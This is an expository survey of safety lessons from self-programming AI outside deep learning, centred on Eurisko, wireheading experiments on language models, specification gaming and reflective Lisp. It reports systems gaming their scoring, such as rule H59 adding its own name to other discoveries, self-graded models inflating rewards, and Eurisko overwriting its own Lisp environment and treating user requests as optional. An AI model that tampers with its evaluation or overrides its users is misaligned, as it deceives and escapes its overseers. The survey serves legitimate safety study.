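# Safety Lessons from Self-Programming AI Systems Outside Deep Learning

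## What self-programming is and what can be held fixed

Self-programming is a computer system's ability to add to, change or delete parts of its own program while it runs. Since the 1970s, researchers have built a number of AI systems with this ability without deep learning, the training of large neural networks that dominates the field today. Training a neural network alters millions or billions of numerical weights, and a person can seldom tell what any one of them does. The older systems altered rules, short procedures and logical statements, which a person could in principle read before and after the change. They therefore offer AI safety researchers evidence about what happens when a system rewrites itself and what keeps the process under control.

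### A working definition

*Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012), the editorial of a special journal issue, defines a program as a structure of actions drawn from a finite set that a system can execute. Data are whatever the system cannot execute. The same text can be a program to a programmer and data to a compiler, so the distinction depends on the level of description. The editorial defines self-programming as the production of programs by the system itself. The designers supply the principles in advance, and the system works out the details at run time from its own experience.

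The editorial distinguishes three levels of self-programming. At level one, a system composes programs from the actions it already has. At level two, it also creates new actions. At level three, it can change the principles by which it does these things, which may mean replacing code that its designers wrote. Some program must control each of these processes, so "eventually the regress will stop at a certain level". Whatever is at that level is the fixed core, the part of the system that its own operation cannot change. Thórisson and colleagues expect a system with more levels to be more flexible, less stable and harder to analyze. They also concede that self-programming is no advantage by itself, because it gives a system more ways to go wrong.

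Much of machine learning falls outside this definition. A spam filter that raises the weight of the word "prize" changes its behavior by tuning a parameter, but it does not compose anything from actions. Automatic programming, in which a tool turns a high-level specification into executable code, does not qualify either. The specification fixes everything the code will do, and Thórisson and colleagues liken the process to compiling. The tool also does not change its own program.

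Genetic programming keeps a population of candidate programs, scores them, and breeds new candidates from the best. The editorial counts it as an approach to self-programming, but for safety it helps to distinguish the two, because a separate process edits the candidates, and by design they cannot change that process or the scoring. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) calls this arrangement, in which one component optimizes another, "non-recursive optimization", a term borrowed from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Such systems still belong in the comparison because they show how scoring can fail even when the editing process stays fixed.

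Not everyone accepts that a line exists. Goertzel (2011), in *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features*, imagines two systems that run the same ten cognitive processes. In one the designers have built the processes into the architecture; in the other they have loaded them as content on top of a very simple operating layer. The same improvement to the same process would then be self-programming in one system and mere learning in the other. Goertzel proposes a matter of degree instead. For a feature *x* of a system over a period *T*,

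self-programming(*x*; *T*) = amount of learning about *x* during *T* × intelligence-criticality of *x* during *T*,

where a feature is intelligence-critical to the extent that changes in it help to predict changes in the system's intelligence. The measure has a gap from the point of view of safety: Goertzel counts as learning only those changes that raise intelligence, so a self-made change that damages the system scores nothing. But the underlying worry is sound. A process that a system has learned for itself may become more important to its operation than anything in the original code, and its designers may not notice. A list of protected parts, drawn up at the start, can go out of date.

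### Four questions and a toy system

For example, a program might sort an office's incoming messages into folders using a list of rules, each with a condition, an action and a score. One rule files messages containing "invoice" under Accounts and has a score of 12. Another files messages containing "meeting" under Calendar and has a score of 9. For each message, a small interpreter finds the rules whose conditions match and executes the one with the highest score. A clerk then marks the result right or wrong, and the interpreter raises or lowers that rule's score by one point.

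Some rules act on other rules. After every hundred messages, the interpreter deletes the lowest-scoring filing rule and runs an editing rule, which copies the highest-scoring filing rule and randomly changes part of the copy. Editing rules can also edit one another. Since a new rule needs a starting score, the designers included an action that writes a number into a score field.

Four questions bring out what matters for safety here, and they apply to any self-programming system:

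1. What can the system change? In the mail program, every rule in the list, including the editing rules and, through the score-writing action, the scores.
2. What judges a change? The clerk's marks, which the interpreter converts into scores. Whatever decides whether a change counts as an improvement is the evaluator. It may be a score, a test suite, a proof or a person.
3. What can the system not change? The interpreter and the stock of actions, which form the fixed core.
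4. Who can stop or reverse a change? The clerk can switch the program off. If the interpreter also saves the list every night, the clerk can bring back yesterday's version. Undoing a self-made change and restoring the earlier state is rollback.

When Yampolskiy surveyed the field, it was still unclear for more ambitious designs whether the encoded goals and the verification code must stay unchanged while a system rewrites the rest of itself, and whether anyone can pause the process partway.

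A good score also doesn't show which part of the system deserves the reward, a problem called credit assignment. If a new invoice rule does well, some of the credit arguably belongs to the editing rule that made it and some to the rule that the editing rule copied. One of the earliest program-writing machines failed at this problem. Richard Friedberg's learning machine of the late 1950s generated 64-instruction programs for a simulated computer and reinforced individual instructions whenever a whole program succeeded. It took about a thousand times longer than random guessing would have. In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) then compared improved versions with and without the scoring and concluded that grading individual instructions can aid learning. The evidence was thin, since the improved machine still did slightly worse than chance. An instruction contributes to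 a program only in combination with others, so a program's success is weak evidence about any one of them.

### When a rule can write its own score

Now suppose that a few random edits to copies of the invoice rule produce a rule that files any message containing the word "the" under Miscellaneous and sets its own score to 1,000. The new rule inherits a score of 12, enough to beat the meeting rule. The first time it runs, its score jumps to 1,000. The clerk marks the filing wrong, and the score drops to 999. At the next message the rule runs again and resets its score to 1,000 before the clerk can mark it down, so no number of bad marks will dislodge it.

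The invoice and meeting rules now rarely run, so they gain no score and the interpreter eventually deletes them. The editing rule keeps copying the highest-scoring rule, which is now the faulty one. Average scores climb while the share of correctly filed messages collapses, and anyone who watched only the scores would conclude that the program was improving. Random variation and selection by score are enough to cause this, even if no part of the program understands scores or intends to cheat.

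A short proof shows why better learning does not prevent this. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, consider a system whose reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. One action, always available, tampers with the measurement and yields the full reward of 1. Any action that affects the reward only through the task yields at most *r*, which is less than 1. Let γ be the weight that the system gives to reward one step later, at least 0 and below 1. Tampering at every step is then worth 1/(1 − γ). Honest work for one step, followed by whatever earns the most reward, is worth at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). Tampering is therefore worth at least 1 − *r* more, whatever the value of γ. If the best honest filing rule would earn 0.95 on this scale, tampering still earns 0.05 more.

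The proof concerns the best available policy, which a real learner might never find. Africa and Ting therefore trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks, varying only the source of the reward. When Llama was rewarded according to its own grades for summarizing news articles, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside measure as the reward, accuracy reached about 0.20. When the models still graded themselves but the grade did not affect the reward, the average excess of grade over accuracy on summaries fell from about 0.92 to 0.55, and on arithmetic and movie reviews it was close to zero or negative. Separating the grade from the reward thus removed the incentive to inflate grades, but some overconfidence remained. These were small models with a very simple way to cheat, and Africa and Ting caution that more capable models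 might inflate grades for other reasons, such as to influence a decision about deploying them.

*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a system closer to the mail program, an artificial economy called Hayek. Each of its small programs has "wealth" and bids for the right to act. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, and collects any reward from the task plus the next winner's bid. The system removes any program whose wealth falls below its starting capital. Payments conserve money, so in the long run programs can gain wealth only by earning more reward from the task. Under these rules, the economy learned to solve almost all random block-stacking problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high. When Baum and Durdanovic broke the conservation of money in various ways, the system learned to exploit any means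 of creating money and left the hard problems unsolved. They listed Eurisko, a program of self-editing rules whose scoring had failed in a similar way, among systems without such protections.

The remedy for the mail program is to remove the score-writing action and let only the interpreter set scores, which puts the evaluator's records inside the fixed core. A rule can still earn points it doesn't deserve. Suppose the clerk never opens the folder named Unsorted, and the interpreter treats silence as approval. A rule that files every message under Unsorted will then earn a point for each one without touching a score field. In this case the clerk's check is a weak test, meaning one that a wrong program can pass.

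Both failures are forms of specification gaming, or scoring well on the evaluator without doing what the designers wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected about 60 examples in *Specification gaming*. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues use the term reward tampering for cases where a system interferes with the objective or its measurement. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that this can happen wherever the reward function is code the system can reach. A barrier around the scores stops tampering, but the Unsorted rule calls for a better check, such as holding some tests back. *SpecBench* (2026) measures gaming by present-day coding agents this way,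 comparing their results on visible and hidden tests.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) argues that building an agent with no incentive to change its own goals should be more robust than trying to keep a highly intelligent agent away from its own code. It defines agents for which every optimal policy is essentially free of such changes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a related result for an agent that judges each proposed change by its current utility function. A mail program designed this way would reject the faulty rule, because the rule misfiles messages. But the guarantee requires an agent that can predict the consequences of its edits, and a list of rules under random copying cannot do this. Even the formal models keep something fixed. In two earlier treatments that the 2011 paper discusses, the agent can rewrite its program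 but not the "unalterable program execution hardware" that runs it.

Rollback has to cover whatever these measures miss, although restoring the list does not put misfiled messages back. The rules must not be able to change the saved copies, or a faulty rule could overwrite them. Goertzel suggests that a system might learn to recognize its critical parts and back itself up before changing them. It would be safer for the interpreter to save a copy before every change, since a system that misidentifies its critical parts could change one without a backup. Someone must also notice the fault. Yampolskiy warns that errors too small to affect performance may build up over many rounds of self-modification, in which case yesterday's copy may be faulty too.

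### Who built these systems, and why

Several research communities arrived at self-programming separately. In symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules and symbols, researchers built Eurisko and the problem-solving architecture Soar, which turns its experience into new rules. Programming-language researchers wrote versions of Lisp with reflection, which lets a program inspect a representation of itself and change how it runs by editing that representation. Researchers in evolutionary computation developed genetic programming and, later, tools that repair faulty software by trial and selection. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed learners that modify their own learning methods. A later community pursued artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can take on any kind of task, and built the reasoning system NARS and the self-extending architecture AERA.

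Most of these researchers wanted to make systems more capable. Thórisson and colleagues argued that hand-coding was unlikely ever to produce human-level general intelligence. The call for papers for their special issue, from the Icelandic research institute IIIM, described self-programming as necessary for a system to learn whole new sets of skills. In their 2009 conference paper *Self-Programming*, Nivel and Thórisson wanted a Mars rover that could respond to unforeseen events without a programmer stepping in once it was in service. That aim conflicts with the concern behind the fourth question, because the rover was meant to work without human intervention.

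Few of the builders ran experiments on safety, so the evidence has to come from bug reports, design notes and later audits by other people. Baum and Durdanovic reported the exploitation of created money in a few sentences of a long paper about solving puzzles. Nivel and Thórisson mention near the end of their paper that "at this stage of development" they had kept much of the seed, the code and knowledge supplied at the start, out of the system's reach, including its drives, the top-level goals from which it derives others. The wording suggests a temporary limitation more than a safeguard. An earlier version of the system controlled the stage machinery for live theatre over a total of 20 days. They report that it worked reliably, but they were short of money and time and did no formal evaluation. Such records can establish that a failure happened, but they are much weaker evidence that none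 did, because builders had little reason to write down a fault that never spoiled a result.

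## Eurisko: rules that rewrote rules

Eurisko was a program that looked for new concepts in fields such as mathematics and circuit design by applying hundreds of heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but can fail. A heuristic could also inspect, change or create other heuristics. Douglas Lenat conceived the program in 1976 and developed it at Stanford University. His paper *EURISKO* (1983) gives the fullest account of how it worked and how it went wrong.

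Eurisko's predecessor, the Automated Mathematician (AM), could not change its own heuristics. It started from basic concepts of set theory and modified and combined them until it arrived at numbers, addition, multiplication and primes. After about 200 discoveries, its output began to deteriorate. Johnson (1984), a journalist who interviewed Lenat, reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the share of worthwhile concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and that AM began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets did not suit arithmetic, and that a discovery program would have to develop new heuristics whenever it entered a new domain.

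### Units, slots and Worth

Eurisko stored its knowledge in units, which were records with named fields called slots. Each weapon in a game had a unit, as did each mathematical operation, heuristic and even kind of slot. The unit EnergyGun, for example, described a weapon in a war game about space fleets. Its slots recorded what kind of thing an energy gun is, where to find its firing range, who had created the unit and when.

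Two more slots held scores between 0 and 1,000. The Worth score measured how useful energy guns were on a ship. It fell from 500 to 100 over many simulated battles, because it was possible to buy enough armor to make a ship invulnerable to them. The MyWorth score measured how useful studying the unit had been to Eurisko. It fell from 500 to 400 after the program compared energy guns with other weapons for a while and found nothing interesting. Heuristics also had scores, and other things being equal, the program preferred those with a higher Worth.

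The energy gun also shows how loosely these scores tracked causes. Eurisko derived a rule from the weapon's poor record that a weapon which cannot hit anything at one range is probably not worth buying in quantity. Energy guns could not hit at long range, but they were failing because of armor. This mistake in credit assignment happened to do no harm, and Lenat thought the rule was a good one anyway.

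Eurisko kept proposed tasks on agendas, one for each broad topic, and stored reasons and a priority with each task. It ran three nested loops, choosing a topic, then a task from that topic's agenda, then the heuristics that seemed relevant to the task. After each stage it ran a post-mortem that recorded the time and memory used and the results. A heuristic that fired might fill in a slot, create a unit or add tasks to an agenda.

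Lenat did not separate rules from rules about rules. A heuristic for generalizing any operator with a good record could also generalize another heuristic, because heuristics were operators with records too. Eurisko later defined a separate class of rules that work on rules, partly because its records showed that working on rules took much longer. To test a new rule, the program might have to build and test a dozen new concepts.

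At the start, Eurisko could change almost any part of itself. Its heuristics, kinds of slots and control loops were all units, and the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code.

### Why the code had to be in small pieces

Lenat's first attempts to apply heuristics to heuristics failed. Each heuristic then had two main slots, IF and THEN, and each slot held a large block of Lisp code, sometimes more than a page long. Editing a block without understanding it nearly always produced a useless or harmful rule.

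AM had escaped this problem because many mathematical concepts have very short definitions in Lisp. Its test for a set of sets, for instance, checked that the thing was a set and that every element of it was a set. Replacing "set" with "list" in both places gives a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Heuristics had no such natural fit with Lisp, so Lenat had to create one.

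Lenat split IF and THEN into dozens of narrower slots. Many rules printed something at the end of their run, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing code there. He repeated this for other kinds of tests and actions until no general IF or THEN slot remained. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old editing operations again produced a high percentage of valid heuristics. Lenat gives no exact percentages, but he says changes to Lisp functions stored this way made sense "almost all the time", compared with almost never for large opaque blocks.

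Slot types also helped make self-editing productive, and they made it easier to monitor, because each type carried expectations about a slot's contents. For example, code in the slot ThenDefineNewConcepts was expected to create new units, usually by copying and modifying old ones, and to take about ten seconds per unit. An editing rule could use these expectations to choose a plausible change, and the program could use them to detect a bad one. Each rule had a quick test of whether it might be relevant and a slower test of whether it really was. If a new rule's quick test took longer than its slow one, the program could detect the fault from its timing records and correct it. This happened many times with rules that other rules had written.

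Lenat also thought that the deeper kinds of change had to be rare. A companion paper, *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983), describes the creation and modification of heuristics as "potentially explosive" and holds that changes to the language in which a program represents its knowledge must be rarer still. Eurisko's results in mathematics were consistent with this view. Most of what the program did was ordinary search under rules that a person had written. In about 500 hours of running, it considered a thousand new concepts and judged 200 of them interesting. Of these, eleven were valuable new heuristics and seven were useful new kinds of slot. Lenat was disappointed that none of the heuristics was a powerful one specific to set theory or number theory.

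### How the rules went wrong

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's group was excited but could not at first see what made the rule so valuable. After monitoring it closely, they found that whenever a new conjecture with a high worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson similarly writes that the rule searched for the concepts with the highest Worth and inserted its name in the slot meant for the creator's name.

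H59 raised its Worth by falsifying a record that the scoring relied on, whereas the faulty rule in the mail program wrote a number directly into its own Worth slot. Locking only the score fields would not have stopped H59, because the evaluator's inputs needed protection as well. People found the problem because H59's score was so high that they looked for the reason. A rule falsely credited with a few middling conjectures might have gone unnoticed for a long time.

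In what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment," Eurisko created another new heuristic, which classed all machine-made heuristics as terrible and marked them for deletion. The heuristic was itself machine-made, so it also applied to itself, and Eurisko happened to choose it as one of the first to delete. Lenat rightly attributes this outcome to luck. If Eurisko had reached this heuristic last, it would already have deleted everything it had learned about learning. Lenat describes no automatic rollback that would have restored the deleted rules.

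The case of H12 went better. This heuristic had a long record of use, so another heuristic proposed a task to generalize it. H12's quick relevance test joined several conditions with AND. Eurisko made a copy, H12′, that used OR instead. H12′ passed the quick test much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often, and the test ran no faster. Eurisko detected this and deleted H12′. It then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. They included rules against replacing AND with OR in any IF slot of a heuristic, generalizing the quick relevance test, and changing the main connective in any slot.

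Most of these lessons were too sweeping. The program followed each one only with some probability and recorded how it performed. Eventually the first and a variant of the second became permanent. The recovery worked because the mistake did little harm and showed up directly in the records. H59 had corrupted the records, so the same procedure could not have caught it.

Eurisko did more damage when Lenat let it work on Lisp itself. He supplied units for 200 common functions of Interlisp, the dialect in which the program ran, and for about half of Eurisko's own functions. The Lisp functions included EQUAL, which tests whether two structures have the same contents, and EQ, which is faster and tests whether they are the same object in memory. Eurisko conjectured correctly that EQ is a special case of EQUAL, and began replacing EQUAL with EQ in its own code. Most of these replacements were bugs,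 because two lists can have the same contents without being the same object. A few were improvements. The program also exposed a fault in Interlisp that made EQUAL needlessly slow when its two arguments were identical. Lenat reports that in another run it came up with a function that timed EQUAL to determine whether two equal lists were the same object.

Next, Eurisko defined the class of things that can never be EQUAL without also being EQ. These are Lisp's atoms, the indivisible symbols from which programs build lists. With that concept, Eurisko could apply list-editing operations to atoms and overwrite parts of them. In Lenat's words, "it was able to destroy its environment", and once it had this capability the damage was hard to prevent. Nothing enforced a boundary around the Lisp system as part of the fixed core, even though Eurisko could not run without it. A program that can modify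 the system it runs on can break that system by accident, as Eurisko did while looking for interesting classes of objects.

Some failures occurred when Eurisko removed a condition from a test. In Lisp, AND evaluates its conditions in order and stops at the first that fails, so programmers often use an early condition to guard a later one. For example, a test might check that a value is a number before doing arithmetic with it. Without that check, the arithmetic can fail with an error. After a series of such errors, Eurisko derived a heuristic that recommended removing conditions from an AND only when they were independent, not when they had to be evaluated in sequence.

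Eurisko's least successful edits were to its control loops. Lenat had represented them as units so that the program could improve them, but its attempts "always resulted in bugs". He attributed this to the program's inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning. The representation still allowed Eurisko to explain to a user what it was doing and why, and to compare its running times with past averages.

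### The protected meta-level and the other controls

If Lenat had responded to H59 by adding a heuristic that strikes false names from the list of discoverers, that heuristic would also have been a unit, so other heuristics could have generalized it, narrowed it, lowered its Worth or deleted it. Any variant of H59 that appeared after such a change would have kept collecting credit, and its high score would have led the program to use it more. Lenat writes that stopping this type of cheating was "particularly difficult" because rules with full access to the code also had access to any safeguard in it.

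His group settled on a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify, which gave Eurisko the fixed core it had largely lacked. The one-sentence account of this remedy leaves out what the protected code contained, how the protection worked, and whether any rule ever got around it. To stop H59, the protected code must have included at least some of the code that credited discoveries. The group added the protection in response to a failure, whereas the designers of AERA, a much later architecture, excluded the system's motivation from rewriting at the outset.

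Other controls limited how much damage a bad rule could do. Before working on a task, Eurisko set limits on the time and memory the task could use, and it stopped work when the task exceeded them, although it could revise the limits as the rules ran. It also tracked the average running time of each function and how much that time varied, which helped it detect possible infinite loops, even those not apparent from the structure of the code. Johnson mentions mutant heuristics that did little except trigger themselves repeatedly.

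During the work on the war game, which took 1,300 hours of computing time, Lenat left the program running overnight on one or more Xerox 1100 workstations and reviewed the results each morning, after about 12 hours of machine time. He removed heuristics that he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those that he "understood and liked". At that rate he would have reviewed the rules about a hundred times, and a faulty rule could usually do harm for only one night before he checked it.

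Lenat's morning review was probably the strongest control Eurisko had, but it makes it harder to tell what the program would have done on its own. Lenat thought it would have corrected many of the errors itself, after wasting "inordinate amounts of time" on them. He may have been right, but nobody ran the experiment without him. He may have removed some rules before anyone understood them, and those rules might have developed into something like H59. Lenat also rewarded rules he understood over obscure ones that worked just as well, which would have made every later review easier.

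### Users who could request but never demand

One of Lenat's design principles for Eurisko was that the program always had the initiative: "the user can request but never demand". When a user asked to change a concept, Eurisko put the request on its agenda with a very high but finite priority. If the user chose a topic, tasks on that topic gained weight, but a task on another topic could still come first if its rating was high enough. Eurisko also tried to respond quickly to interruptions typed at the keyboard. Lenat describes this as courtesy, defined only by the program's rules.

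Eurisko varied its courtesy according to its model of each user. It guessed a new user's profession and temperament from small signs, such as writing the square root of −1 as *j* rather than *i*, which suggests an engineer. Lenat believed AI researchers enjoyed seeing a program keep full control. With mathematicians, Eurisko would "simulate being a quite subservient program".

Lenat wanted a co-researcher that would stay with a promising idea, and the arrangement was harmless for a program that ran on his own workstations. It has an obvious flaw as a means of control, because rules set the priority of a user's request and rules could edit rules. A heuristic that sped up the program by handling fewer interruptions might have scored well, and users would then have lost influence without anyone deciding that they should. Lenat reports no such case. The operator could presumably still stop the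 machine, but that is a cruder form of control than correcting the program while it runs.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko is best known for playing a war game, the Trillion Credit Squadron version of Traveller. Each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, following more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship has about 50 parameters and a fleet can have up to 100 ships, so no one could try every design. Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko then varied the fleet, simulated battles between the variants, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Johnson puts the number of battles at about 10,000. Over 1,300 hours, that is roughly eight minutes per battle, within the 2 to 30 minutes Lenat gives.

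Eurisko's fleet, which won the national tournament in July 1981, had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and equipped with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 ships with one huge gun each. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the opponent lost 5. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the opponent had 1.

Many of the fleet's advantages came from gaps in the rules. In Traveller, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 people on board and did not affect the ship's ability to fight. Another design was a tiny unarmed vessel so agile that almost nothing could hit it. The idea came from a simulated battle in which one side's only survivor was a lifeboat that the enemy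 could not hit, round after round. In the 1981 final, Lenat told his opponent that if he were losing, he would leave this vessel alone at the front, withdraw the other ships for repairs, and start the battle again, as often as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

For 1982, the organizers banned repairs to damaged ships, which made the unhittable vessel nearly worthless, and they slowed a maneuver in which damaged warships traded places with ships held in reserve. According to Lenat, the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. Under the new rules, a fleet did better if a damaged ship fired on itself and sank, because a slow ship would have reduced the whole fleet's agility. Eurisko's new fleet was fast and completely unarmored, the opposite of the old one, and it won again.

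Whether this was specification gaming depends on whose specification one means. The program met Lenat's goal of winning the tournament, but not the Traveller designers' goal of a contest between plausible fleets. Lenat acknowledges that the program found "unrealistic loopholes" in a simulation and that little of what it found would apply to real naval design. He considered its lack of common sense an advantage, since it had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like. But a search this good at finding gaps in a rulebook will also find gaps in its own scoring rules, as H59 showed. The organizers' experience also suggests that closing loopholes one at a time, after someone has exploited them, is a weak defense against such a search.

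Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them, and he recognized the rest. One of the designs he recognized was a fighter that carried just enough equipment to reach the battle without a carrier and then jettisoned it. Eurisko came upon this tactic more or less by accident and did not rate it highly.

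### How far to trust the record

Retellings tend to leave out the 60%. The reference article on LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss AI risk, calls Eurisko one of the first recursively self-improving systems and mentions its "legendary status". The legend grew partly because outsiders had so little to examine. Even the account of why Eurisko stopped competing rests on Lenat's word. In the paper he submitted in August 1982, he was looking forward to the 1983 contest. Two years later he told Johnson that the organizers had threatened to end the tournaments if Eurisko entered and won again, and that he had therefore stayed away.

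Some of Lenat's contemporaries doubted his reporting. Bobrow (1981), in *Your Paper on Heuristics*, a message to Lenat about a draft, complained that the draft contained so much advertising that the results were hard to make out. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, argued more broadly against research built on large, impressive programs whose theoretical content is unclear. Their example was AM, whose techniques they found "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". They were not criticizing Eurisko, but Lenat wrote both programs in the same style of research.

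Lenat and Brown replied in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence* with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They attributed both AM's success and the difficulty of learning new heuristics to the way AM represented concepts. They also asked where the meaning of a machine's discoveries resides. Their explanation of AM's success is plausible, and the move from 60 lines to 3 supports it, but they arrived at it after the fact. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, counted three different accounts that Lenat had given of AM's success or failure over the years: its heuristics, its representation, and finally its lack of common knowledge about the world. Nobody had rigorously tested any of them. Dietterich suspected that AM's operations produced so many interesting concepts that even a search without heuristics would have found them. As early evidence, he cited a student's program that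 rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms by brute force.

*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) came closest to an independent check. Haase partially rebuilt AM and Eurisko, and an early prototype followed Lenat's descriptions almost directly, so the descriptions cannot have been hopelessly obscure. But he also showed how much a human reader had contributed. When AM "discovered numbers", it had produced a function that turned every list into a list of the same length made up of identical tokens. Lenat named these lists "Numbers" and so connected them with the idea of quantity. The heuristic that produced the function could not work on its own output and never fired successfully again.

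These criticisms weaken the claims about what Eurisko achieved more than the claims about how it failed. Lenat reported the failures as anecdotes, without logs or dates, and a story about a rule that learned to cheat flatters the program's inventor. But H59 needed no more understanding than the faulty rule in the mail program, and the programs in Baum and Durdanovic's economy later exploited similar flaws. The anecdotes cannot show how often such rules appeared or what share of them Lenat caught.

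The source code may eventually help. In later years, Lenat said that he had kept no copy. In November 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer with the online name White_Flame searched for the file names that Lenat's thesis gives for AM, and found his files in SAILDART, a public archive of old computer files from Stanford. The files included AM, Eurisko and material for Traveller. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that they were password-protected during Lenat's lifetime. Another programmer, seveno4, then ran Eurisko "with almost no changes" in Medley, a version of Interlisp that volunteers have adapted to modern computers. The volunteers include original developers, former users and people interested in the history of software (Sengul 2024).

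The recovery shows that a working program existed. *EURISKO*, by seveno4, provides the code and instructions for compiling, starting and stopping it, but reports no results from any run. A new run alone would not reproduce the 1981 fleet, because Lenat decided each morning which rules to keep, and those decisions are not in the program. H59 is a better candidate for a test, which would require finding the protected meta-level in the old files, switching it off, and checking whether a rule that adds its own name to other rules' discoveries appears again.

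## Reflective Lisp: programs that can change their own interpreter

Eurisko's edits to its own control loops always produced bugs. In the same years, other researchers were working out how a program could inspect and change the interpreter that runs it, and then keep running. They worked in Lisp, the family of languages that includes Eurisko's Interlisp. With one small exception, an error corrector in Interlisp, their systems provided the means of self-change, but a programmer chose each change and wrote the code for it. The systems therefore had no evaluator to game, and nothing like Eurisko's H59 could arise. Their faults came only from the mechanisms of self-change.

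### Programs as lists

A Lisp program is a list whose first item is the operation. For example, `(+ 2 3)` is both a list of three items and an instruction to add. A program can build such a list with ordinary list operations and pass it to `eval`, the procedure that runs code. *Reflection and Hyper-Programming in Persistent Programming Systems* (2010) gives a three-line example in which a program stores a function definition as a list, evaluates the list to create the function, and then calls the function.

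Adding a function to a Lisp program does not change the interpreter that runs it. The interpreter looks up variables, calls procedures and keeps track of what to do next, and most Lisps hide its records from the program. Lisp programmers have often written a Lisp interpreter in Lisp, called a metacircular interpreter, but it is only a model, and editing it does not affect the interpreter that is running.

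Brian Cantwell Smith designed the language 3-Lisp in the early 1980s to close this gap. *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* sets three requirements for a reflective system. First, the system needs an account of itself. Second, that account must be causally connected to the running process in both directions, so that it always describes the current state and changing it changes what happens next. Third, the system needs a vantage point from which to examine itself, close enough to see the details but far enough away that its own workings don't get in the way. Smith compares this to a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. A general description of canoeing would not help, nor would a theory that had no effect on the next attempt.

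### A reflective procedure at work

In 3-Lisp, an interpreter written in 3-Lisp runs each program. A second copy runs the first, a third runs the second, and so on without end. Smith calls this a reflective tower. A program accesses the level above by calling a reflective procedure, which runs as if it were part of the interpreter. The interpreter passes it the unevaluated expression in the call; the environment, which records the value of each variable; and the continuation, which represents everything the program has yet to do with the result.

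Wand and Friedman (1988), in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, built a small reflective language called Brown and used it to define an operation that adds a fixed number to a value. With more descriptive names, the definition is:

```
(make-reifier
  (lambda (expression environment continuation)
    (meaning (first expression) environment
      (lambda (value)
        (continuation (+ value (second expression)))))))
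```

Here `make-reifier` marks a procedure as reflective, and `meaning` starts the interpreter on an expression. Suppose *x* is 4 and a program contains `(* 2 (add-immediate x 3))`.

1. The interpreter reaches the inner expression and finds that `add-immediate` is reflective. Without evaluating *x*, it hands over the list `(x 3)`, an environment in which *x* is 4, and a continuation that will double whatever it receives.
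2. The procedure builds a new continuation, which adds 3 to a value and passes the sum to the old one.
3. The procedure restarts the interpreter on *x*, with the old environment and the new continuation. The interpreter finds 4, the new continuation turns it into 7, and the old one doubles it to 14.

If the procedure had supplied an environment in which *x* was 10, the answer would have been 26. The procedure could also have ignored the continuation. Smith defines a procedure called QUIT that does this, so the rest of the computation never runs.

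Programmers can use this mechanism to define operations that other languages must build in. Smith writes IF and QUOTE as ordinary user procedures, along with a simple debugging tool. But a reflective procedure has, in Smith's words, "complete access to all future processing" of the code that called it. If a program calls a reflective procedure and plans to check the result before acting on it, that check is part of the continuation, so the procedure can skip it and leave the program no later step that could detect the omission.

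Smith suggested a dialect in which each reflective procedure would declare what it needed access to and receive only that. A procedure that tests whether a variable has a value, for example, needs the environment but not the continuation. Smith wanted to spare programmers unnecessary detail, but the restriction would also protect the check, because a procedure that never receives the continuation cannot discard it.

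### Running an endless tower on a finite machine

Almost every level of the tower processes only the interpreter's own standard code. Des Rivières (1983), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, calls such levels boring. He numbers the user's program 0 and the interpreter running it 1, and defines a program's degree of introspection, *D*, as the lowest number above which every level is boring. An ordinary program has *D* = 1, since level 1 processes the user's code but level 2 processes only the interpreter's. A program that defines its own reflective procedure has *D* = 2, because some of the user's code runs at level 1 and level 2 has to process it.

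Suppose a conventional implementation, G, can run any program with *D* = 1. Each copy of the interpreter placed between G and the user's program lowers the degree G has to handle by one, so a program with *D* = *n* needs *n* − 1 copies. Since *D* is usually unknown beforehand, G can start with no copies and restart with one more whenever it encounters something it cannot handle. This works for any program whose *D* is finite, but each added level typically slows the program by an order of magnitude or more.

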